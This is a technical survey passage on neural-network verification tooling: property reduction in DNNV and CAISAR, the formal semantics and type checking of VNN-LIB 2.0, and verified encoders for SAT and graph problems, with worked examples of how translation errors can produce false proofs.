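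When Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) presented their tool in *DNNV*, two of the 13 verifiers it supports, Reluplex and Neurify, had properties written into their code. A user with a new property had to change the program.

### Turning a comparison into a bound

Suppose that a network has two outputs and should satisfy y₀ > y₁ for every permitted input, but the verifier accepts only bounds on single outputs. A tool can append a layer with weights (1, −1), which computes

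d = y₀ − y₁.

The property becomes d > 0, and the query asks for an input with d ≤ 0.

The tool can also merge the new layer with the one before it. If y₀ = v₁ and y₁ = v₁ + v₂ + 1, where v₁ and v₂ are ReLU outputs, the merged layer computes d = −v₂ − 1. The edited file then contains neither y₀ nor y₁.

This network violates the property at every input, because d is never above −1. If the tool wrote the weights as (−1, 1), the edited network would compute v₂ + 1, which is at least 1. The query d ≤ 0 would then have no solution, and the verifier would report that the property holds. Marabou's certificate that the query has no solution would be correct. Its matrix would include the coefficients for d but would not distinguish them from the original network's weights.

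When a tool edits a network f into g and replaces the conditions P and Q with P′ and Q′, it must prove that the edit is sound. The edit is sound if every solution of the original query, P(x) and not Q(f(x)), also solves the new one, P′(x) and not Q′(g(x)). The proof normally requires showing that the copied part of g still computes f, and that the added layers together with Q′ reject every output that Q rejects. If the edit adds inputs or splits the query, each original solution must correspond to a solution of at least one new query.

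### How DNNV reduces a property

DNNV users write properties in DNNP, a language embedded in Python. DNNP has a `Forall`, although Cordeiro and colleagues describe the language as lacking quantifiers and strong typing. A specification can import the code that loaded and scaled the training data, so users don't have to copy the scaling by hand.

The user still has to apply the scaling correctly. In an example about small images of clothing, Shriver and colleagues subtract 0.2860 from each pixel and divide by 0.3530, so they also divide the permitted change to a pixel by 0.3530. If a user forgot that second division, a permitted change of 0.1 would cover changes of only about 0.035 in the original image, and the verifier would prove a much weaker property.

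In another example, if the network classifies an image as a coat, the score for "pullover" must be at least the score for "sneaker". With only these three classes and scores c, p and s, DNNV reduces the property as follows.

1. **Negate the property.** A violation has p ≤ c, s ≤ c and p < s. If the negation contains alternatives joined by "or", DNNV creates a separate problem for each.
2. **Rewrite the constraints.** Each takes the form "weighted sum ≤ constant". The strict inequality p < s becomes p − s ≤ −t, where t is the smallest positive number that the computer can represent.
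3. **Add a ReLU unit for each constraint.** The units compute ReLU(p − c), ReLU(s − c) and ReLU(p − s + t). Each returns zero if its constraint holds and a positive number otherwise.
4. **Add two outputs.** One is the sum of the three units, r, and the other is always zero.

The new property is that r is greater than zero for every permitted image. Scores of c = 5, p = 1 and s = 2 violate the original property, and all three units return zero. If instead p = 2 and s = 1, the last unit returns slightly more than 1, so r is positive. Because the new property compares two outputs, even a verifier that only checks a classifier's label can handle it.

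Shriver and colleagues give a pen-and-paper proof that the original property holds if and only if all the new properties hold. The proof assumes separate linear constraints on inputs and outputs, so it does not cover the car's property, which combines the controller's output with the sensor readings. The last step also restricts inputs to between 0 and 1, whereas the algorithm uses the ranges given in the property. The restriction is probably a slip, since the scaled pixels in the clothing example run from about −0.81 to 2.02.

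DNNV's treatment of strict inequalities is a more serious gap. DNNV replaces "less than b" with "at most c", where c is the next representable number below b. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that there is no largest real number below b, but many verifiers reason about real numbers. Suppose the property is y ≥ 1, so a violation has y < 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, DNNV's query becomes approximately y ≤ 0.99999994. If the network's exact output is always 0.99999996, a verifier that reasons about real numbers finds no solution. But when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, that output can round down to 0.99999994, which violates the property. The query y ≤ 1 would be sound for both real and 32-bit numbers.

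### Simplifying the network

DNNV also rewrites the network to remove operators that a verifier does not support. It folds batch normalisation into an earlier layer, merges consecutive fully connected layers, removes operations that do nothing and moves activation functions past reshaping steps. Shriver and colleagues require the new network to return the same output as the original for every input. They describe seven simplifications but do not prove that these meet the requirement.

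DNNV merges two convolutions only if neither uses zero padding. This prevents the mistake described in the ONNX section, where folding a normalisation into a later convolution gives wrong results at the edge if the convolution pads its input with zeros.

Another simplification moves an explicit padding step into the convolution or max-pooling operator that follows it. Max-pooling returns the largest value in a small region, and its built-in padding normally doesn't count as a value. If the region contains −3 and −2 and the explicit step adds a zero, max-pooling returns 0 in the original network but −2 in the simplified one. Shriver and colleagues state no condition that excludes this case, although the program may contain one.

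When a verifier returns a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it and confirms that it violates the property.

Shriver and colleagues evaluated DNNV by counting which verifiers could run on which of 19 benchmarks. Of the 223 pairs of verifier and benchmark that might be possible, 68 were supported without DNNV and 166 with it. With DNNV, the verifier nnenum could run on 13 benchmarks instead of one. These figures are good evidence that editing makes verifiers more widely usable, but the study did not compare the verifiers' answers before and after the edits.

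### CAISAR's specifications and graph editing

CAISAR extends the program-verification platform Why3, and its users write specifications in Why3's language, WhyML. They can load several networks, apply one to the output of another, and state a property for every entry in a dataset. *The CAISAR Platform* lists nine tools that can receive the resulting problems, including Marabou, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, nnenum and three general-purpose logic solvers. AIMOS, also among the nine, is a testing tool, so passing its tests does not prove the property.

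Vehicle has a more expressive type system than CAISAR. Its types can record the size of a tensor, whereas CAISAR users state a vector's length as a separate condition. Cordeiro and colleagues noted in 2025 that Vehicle connected to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and could not make several work together. Vehicle's advantage is that it can export verified properties to proof assistants. *The CAISAR Platform* describes no equivalent, although Why3 itself can send goals to interactive provers.

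CAISAR's language could describe several networks before the platform could verify such specifications. According to CAISAR's announcement of version 2.0 in 2024, graph editing made the translation possible. An example in *The CAISAR Platform* requires, for all permitted x₀, x₁ and ε, that

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express this property because the formula uses two networks, feeds one into the other and does arithmetic on an input. CAISAR therefore builds a new network, nn₃, with inputs x₀, x₁ and ε. This network contains two copies of nn₁, one copy of nn₂ and nodes for the two additions. The property becomes nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0, which is a bound on one output.

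CAISAR builds nn₃ by replacing each operation in the formula with a matching node. It does this only for simple arithmetic, because few verifiers support ONNX's operator for conditional expressions. It also cannot directly handle alternating quantifiers or vectors of unknown length.

A wiring mistake could make the new query too weak. Suppose CAISAR passed x₁ to nn₂ instead of x₁ + ε. All the dimensions would still match, but the query would test the formula with ε = 0. A network that satisfied the inequality at ε = 0 but violated it at ε = 0.1 would pass.

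*The CAISAR Platform* says the rewriting should keep the new formula equivalent to the old one, but does not prove that it does. A proof could proceed by induction on the formula, showing for each rule that the new node computes the same value as the operation it replaces. This would require precise definitions of both the node and the operation. CAISAR's built-in functions, including the one that applies a network to a vector, are not defined in WhyML and get their meaning from CAISAR's interpreter. The ONNX operators used in the new nodes also lack a complete formal definition.

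The release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025) list wider test coverage in version 2.1 and a fix in version 5.0 for a bug in converting networks from NNet to ONNX. One of CAISAR's tests generates an ONNX file and reads back a stored number. This test can detect a corrupted weight, but it does not show that the whole graph computes the right function. This matters even for layers that the property does not affect, because CAISAR generates the edited ONNX file from its internal representation.

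### Do edited networks give the same answers?

The most useful published test of CAISAR's network editing uses the ten ACAS Xu properties. The developers stated each property twice, once with scaled inputs for the original network and once in physical units for an edited network that includes the scaling. A verifier should give the same answer for both versions.

| Verifier | Same answer | Contradictory answers | Timeout or crash on at least one version |
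|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| maraboupy | 1 | 3 | 6 |

PyRAT answered both the original and edited versions of only two properties, although *The CAISAR Platform* concludes that editing preserved PyRAT's outcome for every property. It timed out on the edited versions of four properties that it had proved in their original form. The edits handle each number in a separate node, which slows verifiers designed for large tensors. Marabou could not run any of the edited problems because it does not support the operator that joins these numbers into a vector.

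The contradictions came from maraboupy, Marabou's Python interface. It proved the original versions of properties 4, 5 and 9 but reported counterexamples to the edited versions. Since nnenum proved all three edited versions, the fault is probably in maraboupy rather than in CAISAR's edits. maraboupy also reported a counterexample to the original version of property 10, which Marabou had proved. The developers suggest rounding as a possible cause. They also found that Marabou and maraboupy support different sets of ONNX operators.

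The agreement is only limited evidence that the edit is sound. An unsound edit makes a false property appear true, so the best test is a property already known to be false. Six of nnenum's seven matching answers were for true properties, and those answers would match even if the edit had weakened the query. The seventh was for property 8, which is false, and nnenum found a counterexample in both versions. Property 7 is also false, but nnenum crashed on the edited version.

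CAISAR's developers also tested its translation of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into its network representation. On ten robustness problems, PyRAT gave the same results as SAVer, a specialised verifier. Two of the ten properties were false, so the test might have exposed an unsound translation. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per problem, and SAVer about 0.05 seconds.

### Merging several networks into one file

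The same editing technique can compare two networks. In another example from *The CAISAR Platform*, the outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 for all inputs between 0 and 1. An engineer might want this guarantee after compressing a network. CAISAR merges the two networks into one that runs both on the same input and subtracts one output from the other, so the property becomes a pair of bounds on the difference.

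Some properties must be checked on two copies of the same network, a method called self-composition. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) used it to verify global robustness with Marabou and proved their analysis sound. Global robustness compares pairs of similar inputs throughout the input space, whereas local robustness concerns changes to one chosen input.

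Merging can make verification difficult. All the verifiers that CAISAR's developers tried timed out on the 0.125 property. For a property of two networks in sequence, nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour, while maraboupy reported that the property was false. Maraboupy gave false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, so its answer here needs checking on the original networks.

Roy and colleagues object to merging partly because people do not deploy the merged file. Suppose one device runs nn₁, rounds the result to 8 bits and sends it to another device that runs nn₂. A merged file that passes the unrounded result to nn₂ leaves out a step that could change the final answer. Even without such a step, someone has to show that the merged file computes the same function as the separate files.

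A small program could check much of this by confirming that every node and weight of the original networks reappears in the merged file and that the added connections match the specification. Neither the DNNV paper nor the CAISAR paper describes such a checker. CAISAR can save the files it generates, so users can at least run the original networks on sample inputs, calculate the expression separately and compare the result with the merged network's output.

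Roy and colleagues also object that merging prevents verifiers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. In the toy network from the Marabou section, 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This bound holds in every copy, so a verifier could calculate it once if its input marked the copies as identical. A merged file presents them as separate layers, so the verifier has to recalculate the bound for each copy. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB avoids both problems by letting a query declare several networks and state which ones are the same, although verifiers do not have to support such queries.

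## VNN-LIB 2.0: a typed query language with a formal semantics

VNN-LIB 2.0 also defines mathematically what every query means, so people can now prove that a tool reads or writes queries correctly. Roy and colleagues had to write this definition even though ONNX, the format of the networks that the queries describe, had no such definition.

### Defining a query about an undefined format

The SMT-LIB standard fixes the meaning of every symbol in a query, but the meaning of a VNN-LIB query also depends on the network in a separate file. Copying the network into the query would remove this dependence but require another translation.

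ONNX has no formal semantics, and its developers keep changing it. If VNN-LIB's definition included a definition of today's ONNX, each new ONNX release would require a new version of VNN-LIB.

Roy and colleagues therefore defined VNN-LIB for an unspecified network format. They listed what any such format must supply and called a complete set of answers a *network theory*, written Ψ. It has three parts:

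- **Syntax:** the available number types, such as 32-bit floating-point numbers; the representation of tensors and of whole models; a way to refer to intermediate values inside a model; and an ordered list of each model's outputs.
- **Typing rules:** tests of whether a written number belongs to a number type, whether a tensor or model has a given type and shape, whether a model contains a given intermediate value, and whether two models are *isomorphic*, meaning that they have the same graph but possibly different weights.
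- **Meanings:** the set of values in each number type, the mathematical tensor that each stored tensor represents, the function that a model computes for each of its outputs and intermediate values, and the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic.

The definition of VNN-LIB uses Ψ much as a program uses a parameter. If ONNX gains a new number format, someone has to update Ψ, but VNN-LIB stays the same. Another network format, such as PyTorch's, could also supply a theory.

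Each theory for ONNX would describe one version of its operator set. The query does not name that version, so the verifier reads it from the network file. If a query uses network files with different operator sets, the verifier should currently stop with an error. A record of a verification result should therefore include both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, though people sometimes omit this information.

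No complete network theory for ONNX exists yet, although the ONNX Safety-Related Profile could supply part of one. A theory must assign each model a single function, but ONNX does not fix the order of operations, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. If a theory fixed one order, a proof based on it would not automatically cover a device that uses another.

### The meaning of a query

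The toy network from earlier sections computes

y = −ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

To check that y is less than 1 for all inputs between 0 and 1, an engineer could write:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 1.0))
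```

The declaration introduces a network whose input is a tensor with one row and two columns of 32-bit numbers. Indices start at zero, so `X[0,1]` is x₂. The user connects the name `toy` to an ONNX file only when starting the verifier.

Write N for the declarations, A for the assertions, M for the models that the user supplies, and X for an *input assignment*, which gives a tensor for every declared input. Once M and X are fixed, the network theory determines the value of every declared output and intermediate variable. Roy and colleagues call the resulting list of values the environment, Δ(N, M, X). The query then means:

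there exists an X such that every assertion in A is true in Δ(N, M, X).

The input assignment (0, 1) satisfies the toy query if the theory gives the file its intended function. The environment then assigns Y the value 1, and all five comparisons are true, including 1 ≥ 1, so the query is satisfiable and the property is false. The parser described earlier reads "≥" as ">", which causes a verifier to answer "unsatisfiable" here. With a formal semantics, one can prove that this parser is wrong.

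A verifier that finds a solution returns only the input assignment, because the models determine everything else.

### What the type checker catches

Version 1.0 of the format had no type system. The rules in version 2.0 reject several mistakes that could otherwise change a query, but accept others:

| Mistake | Result in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Using `X[0,2]` when X has shape [1,2] | Rejected, because the index is out of range |
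| Using `X[0]` when X has two dimensions | Rejected, because an index is missing |
| Comparing a 32-bit number with a 64-bit number | Rejected, because the types differ |
| Writing `(<= 1.0 0.0)` | Rejected, because no variable determines the type |
| Supplying a file with input shape [1,32,32,3] for a declared shape of [1,3,32,32] | Rejected, because the shapes differ |
| Swapping `X[0,0]` and `X[0,1]` | Accepted |
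| Requiring X[0,0] to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4 | Accepted |
| Forgetting to negate the property | Accepted |
| Supplying the wrong one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks | Accepted |

In the fourth row, the checker rejects the assertion that 1 is at most 0, which would make any query unsatisfiable. The typing rules catch it only by luck, because a constant takes its type from the variables around it and this assertion has no variables. The contradictory bounds in the seventh row also make the query unsatisfiable, but they pass because they contain a variable.

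Indexing by position also removes the need to flatten a tensor into a list. The ambiguous X4 from the earlier two-by-three example becomes either `X[1,1]` or `X[0,2]`. Verifiers that store arrays column by column still have to convert the positions correctly.

The shape check catches an image file with its colour channels in the wrong place, as in the fifth row, but not one with height and width swapped in a square image. It also doesn't examine the layers inside the network, so it would miss the wrong flattening order described in the ONNX section.

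VNN-LIB 2.0 bans implicit type conversion even where the conversion would be exact, such as from a 16-bit to a 32-bit floating-point number. The ban prevents a verifier from choosing a conversion that the query's author did not intend, but it also rules out some legitimate queries. If one network returns 8-bit integers and a second takes 32-bit floating-point numbers, the author can't assert that the output of the first equals the input of the second, because their types differ and the language has no conversion operator.

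### Several copies of one network

A query may declare several networks, and `equal-to` states that two declarations refer to the same one. The following declarations and assertions search for a violation of monotonicity, a pair of inputs for which the larger input gives the smaller output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,1]))
(declare-network g
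  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,1]))
(assert (<= A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (> B[0,0] D[0,0]))
```

The verifier must reject the query if the user supplies different files for f and g. Without `equal-to`, it would accept any two files with the right shapes and types. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first network returns −x, and the user accidentally supplies a second network that returns 10 − x. Neither network is monotonically increasing, but B is never greater than D over this range, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property appears to hold.

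Two exports of the same network can also fail the test, because `equal-to` requires the same file, not just the same function. This causes an unnecessary error message but no false proof.

For networks with the same graph and different weights, the author can write `isomorphic-to` instead, for example to compare a network with a retrained or compressed version. According to Roy and colleagues, both statements let a verifier share bounds between the networks, but with `isomorphic-to` the verifier must adjust the bounds. In the toy network, 2x₁ + x₂ is at most 3. If retraining changes the weight 2 to 2.5, the sum can reach 3.5, and copying the old bound could make the verifier miss a counterexample.

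### Permission to use real numbers

Roy and colleagues did not want to exclude the many verifiers that treat networks as functions on real numbers, but they wanted the query's author to agree to the approximation. The author agrees by declaring every variable with the type `real` instead of a type such as `float32`, and a query cannot mix `real` with such types.

Roy and colleagues define such queries by building a second network theory from the first. The second theory has only one number type, the real numbers, and needs a function that interprets each model in exact arithmetic. The ONNX file stays the same, and its inputs and outputs only have to match the declared shapes.

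The choice of type can change the correct answer to a query. Suppose a network computes 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1), the sum from the ONNX section that is 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the network theory fixes this order of operations, a query for an output of at most 0.5 is unsatisfiable with `real` and satisfiable with `float32`.

The type also determines how to read a bound such as `X[0,0] <= 0.1`, which version 1.0 did not specify. With `real`, the bound is exactly 0.1, but with `float32`, a network theory could round 0.1 to the nearest 32-bit number or reject it because it has no exact 32-bit form.

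Marabou's certificates concern real numbers, so even if the constraints matched the query exactly, a certificate could establish only the `real` version. Establishing the `float32` version would also require a proof that rounding cannot produce a violation. A verifier that rounds carelessly in its own calculations can still answer a `real` query wrongly.

Replaying a counterexample in the competition does not show which answer is right in exact arithmetic either, because ONNX Runtime's outputs are also rounded, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge.

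### Inputs in the wrong order

When a network has several inputs, the verifier matches the query's input declarations to the inputs in the ONNX file by order and ignores their names. Roy and colleagues chose this so that people would not have to rewrite a query whenever a new export renamed the inputs.

Checking the shapes catches some mistakes in the order of the inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a network takes an image and a list of ten other values, so swapping the two would cause an error. If two inputs have the same shape and type, this check can't detect a swap. For example, suppose a network takes two single numbers, a and b, and returns ReLU(a − b). An engineer wants the output to stay below 0.5 when a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 0.2. The property is false, because the output is 1 when a = 1 and b = 0.

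Suppose the query declares a first, but the exporter wrote b first. The verifier then swaps the ranges for a and b. The network's input a is now at most 0.2, so its output can't exceed 0.2. The query for an output of at least 0.5 is therefore unsatisfiable, and the verifier reports that the property holds, although it is false. The query is well typed, and the verifier solved exactly the problem that the query formally specifies for that file.

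A tool could warn users when the query and the file contain the same input names in different orders. Running the network on an asymmetric example, such as a = 1 and b = 0, would also reveal the swap if the test supplied the inputs by name. Intermediate values do not have this problem, because the author identifies each by its name in the ONNX file.

### The Agda definition and the C++ parser

Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, including its grammar, typing rules and semantics. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) is a frozen copy of this work. Agda checks that the definitions fit together, for example that a function giving meanings to queries covers every construct in the grammar. The definitions take the network theory as a parameter, so a theorem about all network theories would apply to ONNX once someone supplied a theory for it.

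Agda cannot check that the definitions match the standard's printed text. The paper also has small internal discrepancies. Its grammar allows only letters, digits and underscores in names, but one of its examples declares a network called `f-copy`. The printed rule for `isomorphic-to` also appears to end with `equal-to`. Both are probably harmless, but a checker built from the paper could differ slightly from one built from the Agda files.

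Most verifiers will use neither. The standard comes with a C++ library, callable from Python or Julia, that parses queries and checks their types. Matthew Daggitt, one of the standard's designers, introduced an early draft in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025), where he wrote that the standard's developers had extracted the C++ and Python parser automatically from the grammar. Generating a parser this way makes it less likely to accept the wrong syntax, but doesn't show that the type checker follows the typing rules or that a verifier interprets the parsed query correctly.

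Roy and colleagues describe the C++ library as compliant with the standard but report no proof that it agrees with the Agda definition. The published descriptions of the two libraries do not mention such a proof either. A theorem about queries in Agda therefore does not yet apply to the queries that the C++ library passes to a verifier.

Developers could at least compare the two libraries on the same files. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists the Agda library among those that can parse and type-check queries. Test files are available from the 2026 competition, which had about 3,000 specifications and included a version 2.0 form of each benchmark. The comparison should also include deliberately invalid queries, since the competition's files are presumably meant to be valid.

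According to *VNN-LIB Python*, the Python package can also rewrite a query after parsing it. It can simplify linear arithmetic, convert the query into the format of earlier competitions, and put its conditions into *disjunctive normal form*, a list of alternatives joined by "or". For example, "(p or q) and r" becomes "(p and r) or (q and r)". If a bug dropped the second alternative, the verifier would miss every counterexample that satisfies q and r but not p. A proof that the parser is correct would not cover these rewrites.

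Version 1.0.2 of the package also has no provenance record on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, so users cannot confirm from the index alone which source code produced the compiled files. This gap is minor compared with the missing correctness proof, but it adds to the trusted base of any verifier that installs the package from PyPI.

### Adoption by verifiers

Daggitt announced the release of VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025. The official parsers were between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing verifiers, which gives developers a practical reason to switch. He planned for a team of students to offer to upgrade verifiers in early 2026.

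The 2026 competition's extended track gives better evidence of which tools could read the new format than the regular track does. Four of its six benchmarks, with 50 problems each, came only in version 2.0. Their names suggest that they cover non-linear cruise control, isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, monotonicity and a network with several kinds of input. The regular track does not show which tools could read version 2.0, because every benchmark there also came in version 1.0.

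The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, so a tool could earn at most 200 in the extended track from the two benchmarks that also had version 1.0 files. Any points above 200 must have come from benchmarks available only in version 2.0:

| Verifier | Extended-track score | Minimum from benchmarks only in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 600.0 | 400.0 |
| Vibecheck | 574.0 | 374.0 |
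| PyRAT | 478.0 | 278.0 |
| NNV | 271.3 | 71.3 |
| n2v | 178.0 | 0 |
| CORA | 158.0 | 158.0 |

CORA's figure is higher than this method alone would give, because its developers list only two extended-track benchmarks, both only in version 2.0. The total is inconclusive for n2v, although its developers say that it took part in every benchmark.

These scores are good evidence that at least five tools can handle some version 2.0 queries, but weaker evidence that the tools interpret the new constructs correctly. The competition's published count of incorrect results covers only the regular track, and even there an error could go unnoticed if the tools misread a query in the same way.

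PyRAT's developers report support for multiple inputs and networks. Agate also reads version 2.0, while SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. Marabou, the verifier behind the Imandra certificates, did not compete in 2026, so the results don't show whether it supports version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues aim to move the competition fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

A verifier can adopt the standard without supporting all of it. It names subsets of the language, as SMT-LIB does, and defines a command with which a verifier reports its capabilities. A compiler can then avoid sending a query with several networks to a tool that handles only one. *VNN-LIB Solver Database* describes a project that installs each registered verifier, runs this command and stores the reply in a searchable database. The replies are the developers' claims, and the project doesn't test whether the verifiers answer such queries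 correctly.

A common certificate format is still only a proposal, which Roy and colleagues mention as a possible extension along with support for the derivatives of networks. With VNN-LIB's semantics, a certificate checker's theorem could state that if the checker accepts, no input assignment satisfies the query's own assertions for the given network files. Extending the existing Imandra theorem this far would require a network theory for the ONNX files and a proof that the matrix, bounds and ReLU constraints allow every solution of the original query.

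## Proving the translation itself: verified encoders and networks defined inside a proof assistant

No one has yet proved that a neural network verifier's constraints allow every solution of the original query, but researchers have proved the equivalent for logic puzzles and graph problems. Others have defined networks inside a proof assistant, so that a theorem can refer to the network directly.

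### Proving an encoder correct

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula with true-or-false variables has a solution. If there is none, it can produce a certificate, and several checkers for these certificates have been proved correct. Users still have to encode their problem as a formula, which can contain hundreds of thousands of *clauses* (individual conditions). *Verified Encodings for SAT Solvers* (Codel, Avigad and Heule, 2023) describes a library for proving such encodings correct in the proof assistant Lean.

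One of their examples is the constraint that at most one of the variables x₁, …, xₙ is true. The obvious encoding has one clause forbidding each pair, which makes 4,950 clauses for 100 variables. A shorter encoding adds the signal variables s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and three rules:

- if xᵢ is true, sᵢ is true;
- if sᵢ is true, sᵢ₊₁ is true;
- if sᵢ is true, xᵢ₊₁ is false.

A true variable turns on every later signal, and the signals force all later variables to be false. For 100 variables, this takes 296 clauses.

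Codel and colleagues define a formula as encoding a constraint if, for every assignment of the original variables, the constraint holds exactly when some values of the extra variables satisfy the formula. The proof therefore has two directions. If at most one xᵢ is true, turning on the signals from the true one onwards satisfies all the rules. Conversely, if the rules hold, no two of the original variables can both be true.

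An "unsatisfiable" answer depends only on the first direction, that every solution of the original problem extends to a solution of the formula. Suppose a programmer writes xᵢ instead of xᵢ₊₁ in the last rule. The first and last rules now contradict each other whenever xᵢ is true, so x₁ to xₙ₋₁ must all be false. If a puzzle's only solution makes x₁ true, its formula becomes unsatisfiable, and a correct certificate confirms this. In Lean, the proof of the first direction would fail, because no signal values satisfy the rules when x₁ alone is true.

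The same kind of proof would work for a neural network verifier, with the values inside the network in place of the signals. In the toy network from earlier sections, x₁ and x₂ determine z₁, z₂, v₁, v₂, a₁, a₂ and y. The proof would assign these variables the values the network computes, then show that those values satisfy every row, bound and ReLU constraint. The Imandra theorem about Marabou's certificates starts after this step.

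Extra variables can also cause errors when people combine encodings. If two at-most-one constraints shared their signals, a true variable in one would force variables in the other to be false. Codel and colleagues prevent this by passing a supply of unused names from each encoding to the next. They proved that two encodings can be combined safely if both use the supply correctly. Their proof for a Sudoku encoding, which combines many at-most-one constraints, took only 15 lines.

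These proofs concern formulas inside Lean. To use an ordinary solver, Lean writes the formula to a text file, and the solver has to read it correctly. Trestle, a Lean 4 library listed on the package index Reservoir, has a type for encodings that provably match a stated condition. Its developers still list verified certificate checkers as planned.

A verified encoder can also expose errors in other software. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2023) uses Isabelle/HOL to verify an encoding of planning problems, which ask for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Comparing the verified encoder with a state-of-the-art planner showed that the planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. An undetected encoding error would cause this, but other bugs could too.

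### A theorem about the original graph

*End-to-End Verification for Subgraph Solving* (Gocht, McCreesh and colleagues, 2024) joins a verified encoder to a verified proof checker. One of the problems it covers is finding the largest *clique* in a graph. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are connected by an edge.

A simple encoding gives each vertex i a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the vertex is in the clique and 0 otherwise. For every unconnected pair, it requires xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1. The solver then minimises the number of vertices left out. Suppose vertices 0, 1 and 2 are all connected, and vertex 3 is connected only to vertex 2. The constraints are x₀ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1. The best solution leaves out one vertex, so the largest clique has three. If the encoder missed the connection between 0 and 1, it would add x₀ + x₁ ≤ 1. The solver could then correctly prove that at least two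 vertices must be left out, and the user would wrongly conclude that the largest clique has two.

Earlier tools could check the solver's proof, but users had to trust the encoding, the checker and their own interpretation of the result. For a graph with 200 vertices, for example, they had to know that a minimum of 187 meant a largest clique of 13. The new method has three steps:

1. The solver finds an answer and writes a proof based on its own encoding.
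2. An unverified program adds missing details to the proof and matches the solver's constraints to those of the verified encoder.
3. A verified program reads the graph file, builds its own encoding, checks the proof against it and prints a conclusion about the graph.

A mistake in either of the first two steps can make the verified program reject the proof, but cannot make it print a false conclusion. Marabou, by contrast, supplies both the certificate and the query that the checker uses.

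According to the final theorem, if the program prints a clique size, then the input file describes a graph g and the printed number is the size of g's largest clique. The theorem also covers the lower and upper bounds that the program can print. Gocht and colleagues could state these results without the constraints because they proved that a clique of a given size exists exactly when the constraints have a solution with the corresponding number of vertices left out. They wrote the program in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler, so the theorem applies to the machine code that runs.

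The result still depends on:

- the definition of which graph a file describes;
- the definition of the problem, such as what counts as a clique;
- the formal model of the computer on which the program runs, and its agreement with the real one;
- HOL4, the proof assistant in which Gocht and colleagues proved the theorem.

The definition of a clique takes only a few lines, so a person can read it and judge whether it is right. The trusted base no longer includes the definitions of the 0–1 constraints or of the rules for reasoning about them.

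The verified checker reads a longer, more explicit proof than the unverified one. On average, the costs were:

| Problem | Instances verified | Size of the explicit proof relative to the original | Verified checking time relative to unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clique | 50 of 54 | 2.26 times | 3.8 times faster |
| Finding one graph inside another | 1,201 of 1,226 | 10.5 times | 2.4 times slower |
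| Largest common connected subgraph | 690 of 690 | 14.7 times | 9% slower |

Producing the explicit proof took 18% to 43% longer than unverified checking. Failures came from memory limits, files larger than 500 GB and proofs that took more than a week to process. Generating the verified encoding added almost no overhead. By comparison, the Imandra checker for Marabou's certificates was hundreds to thousands of times slower than its C++ counterpart. The two projects check different kinds of proof, but the graph results are good evidence that a verified checker doesn't have to be slow.

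Encodings can be verified for geometric problems as well as discrete ones. *PBLean* (2026), which introduces a Lean checker for the same kind of 0–1 proofs, cites work by Subercaseaux and colleagues, who used Lean to verify the encoding behind the empty hexagon theorem. Other researchers had used a SAT solver to establish this theorem, which is about points in the plane.

### Why networks are harder than graphs

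A graph file gives the number of vertices and a list of edges, so it clearly describes one graph. But ONNX has no formal semantics, as Cordeiro and colleagues pointed out, and VNN-LIB 2.0 takes the meaning of the network as a parameter.

The definition of the input file is a small part of the trusted base for graphs, but it could be the largest part for networks, because a reader would have to check the definition of every operator the network uses. The specification also differs from one network to the next, whereas every user of a clique solver can rely on the same definition of a clique.

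### Defining the network in Lean

Defining the network in the proof assistant's own language can avoid some of these difficulties. CheckINN did this in Imandra in 2022, and other researchers have tried it in Rocq and Isabelle/HOL. Daggitt and colleagues report that all these attempts had trouble scaling and supported only three operators.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. Users of this Lean 4 framework write a network in a PyTorch-like style, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operators. Each operator has a mathematical definition in Lean, so the graph defines a function that users can state theorems about. The operators include convolution, softmax and attention, the main operation in language models. TorchLean uses the same graph to run the network, calculate gradients, bound the network's outputs and check certificates.

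The i-th output of a fully connected layer is defined as bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, which fixes the orientation of W. Each tensor's type includes its shape, and broadcasting is an explicit operation, so a bias with the wrong shape causes a type error instead of silently enlarging the result. Type checking cannot detect a transposed square matrix, because transposing it leaves its shape unchanged.

George and colleagues proved that, for a restricted set of programs, the graph computes the same result as the program the user wrote, for all inputs and weights. They have not proved this for every program TorchLean accepts.

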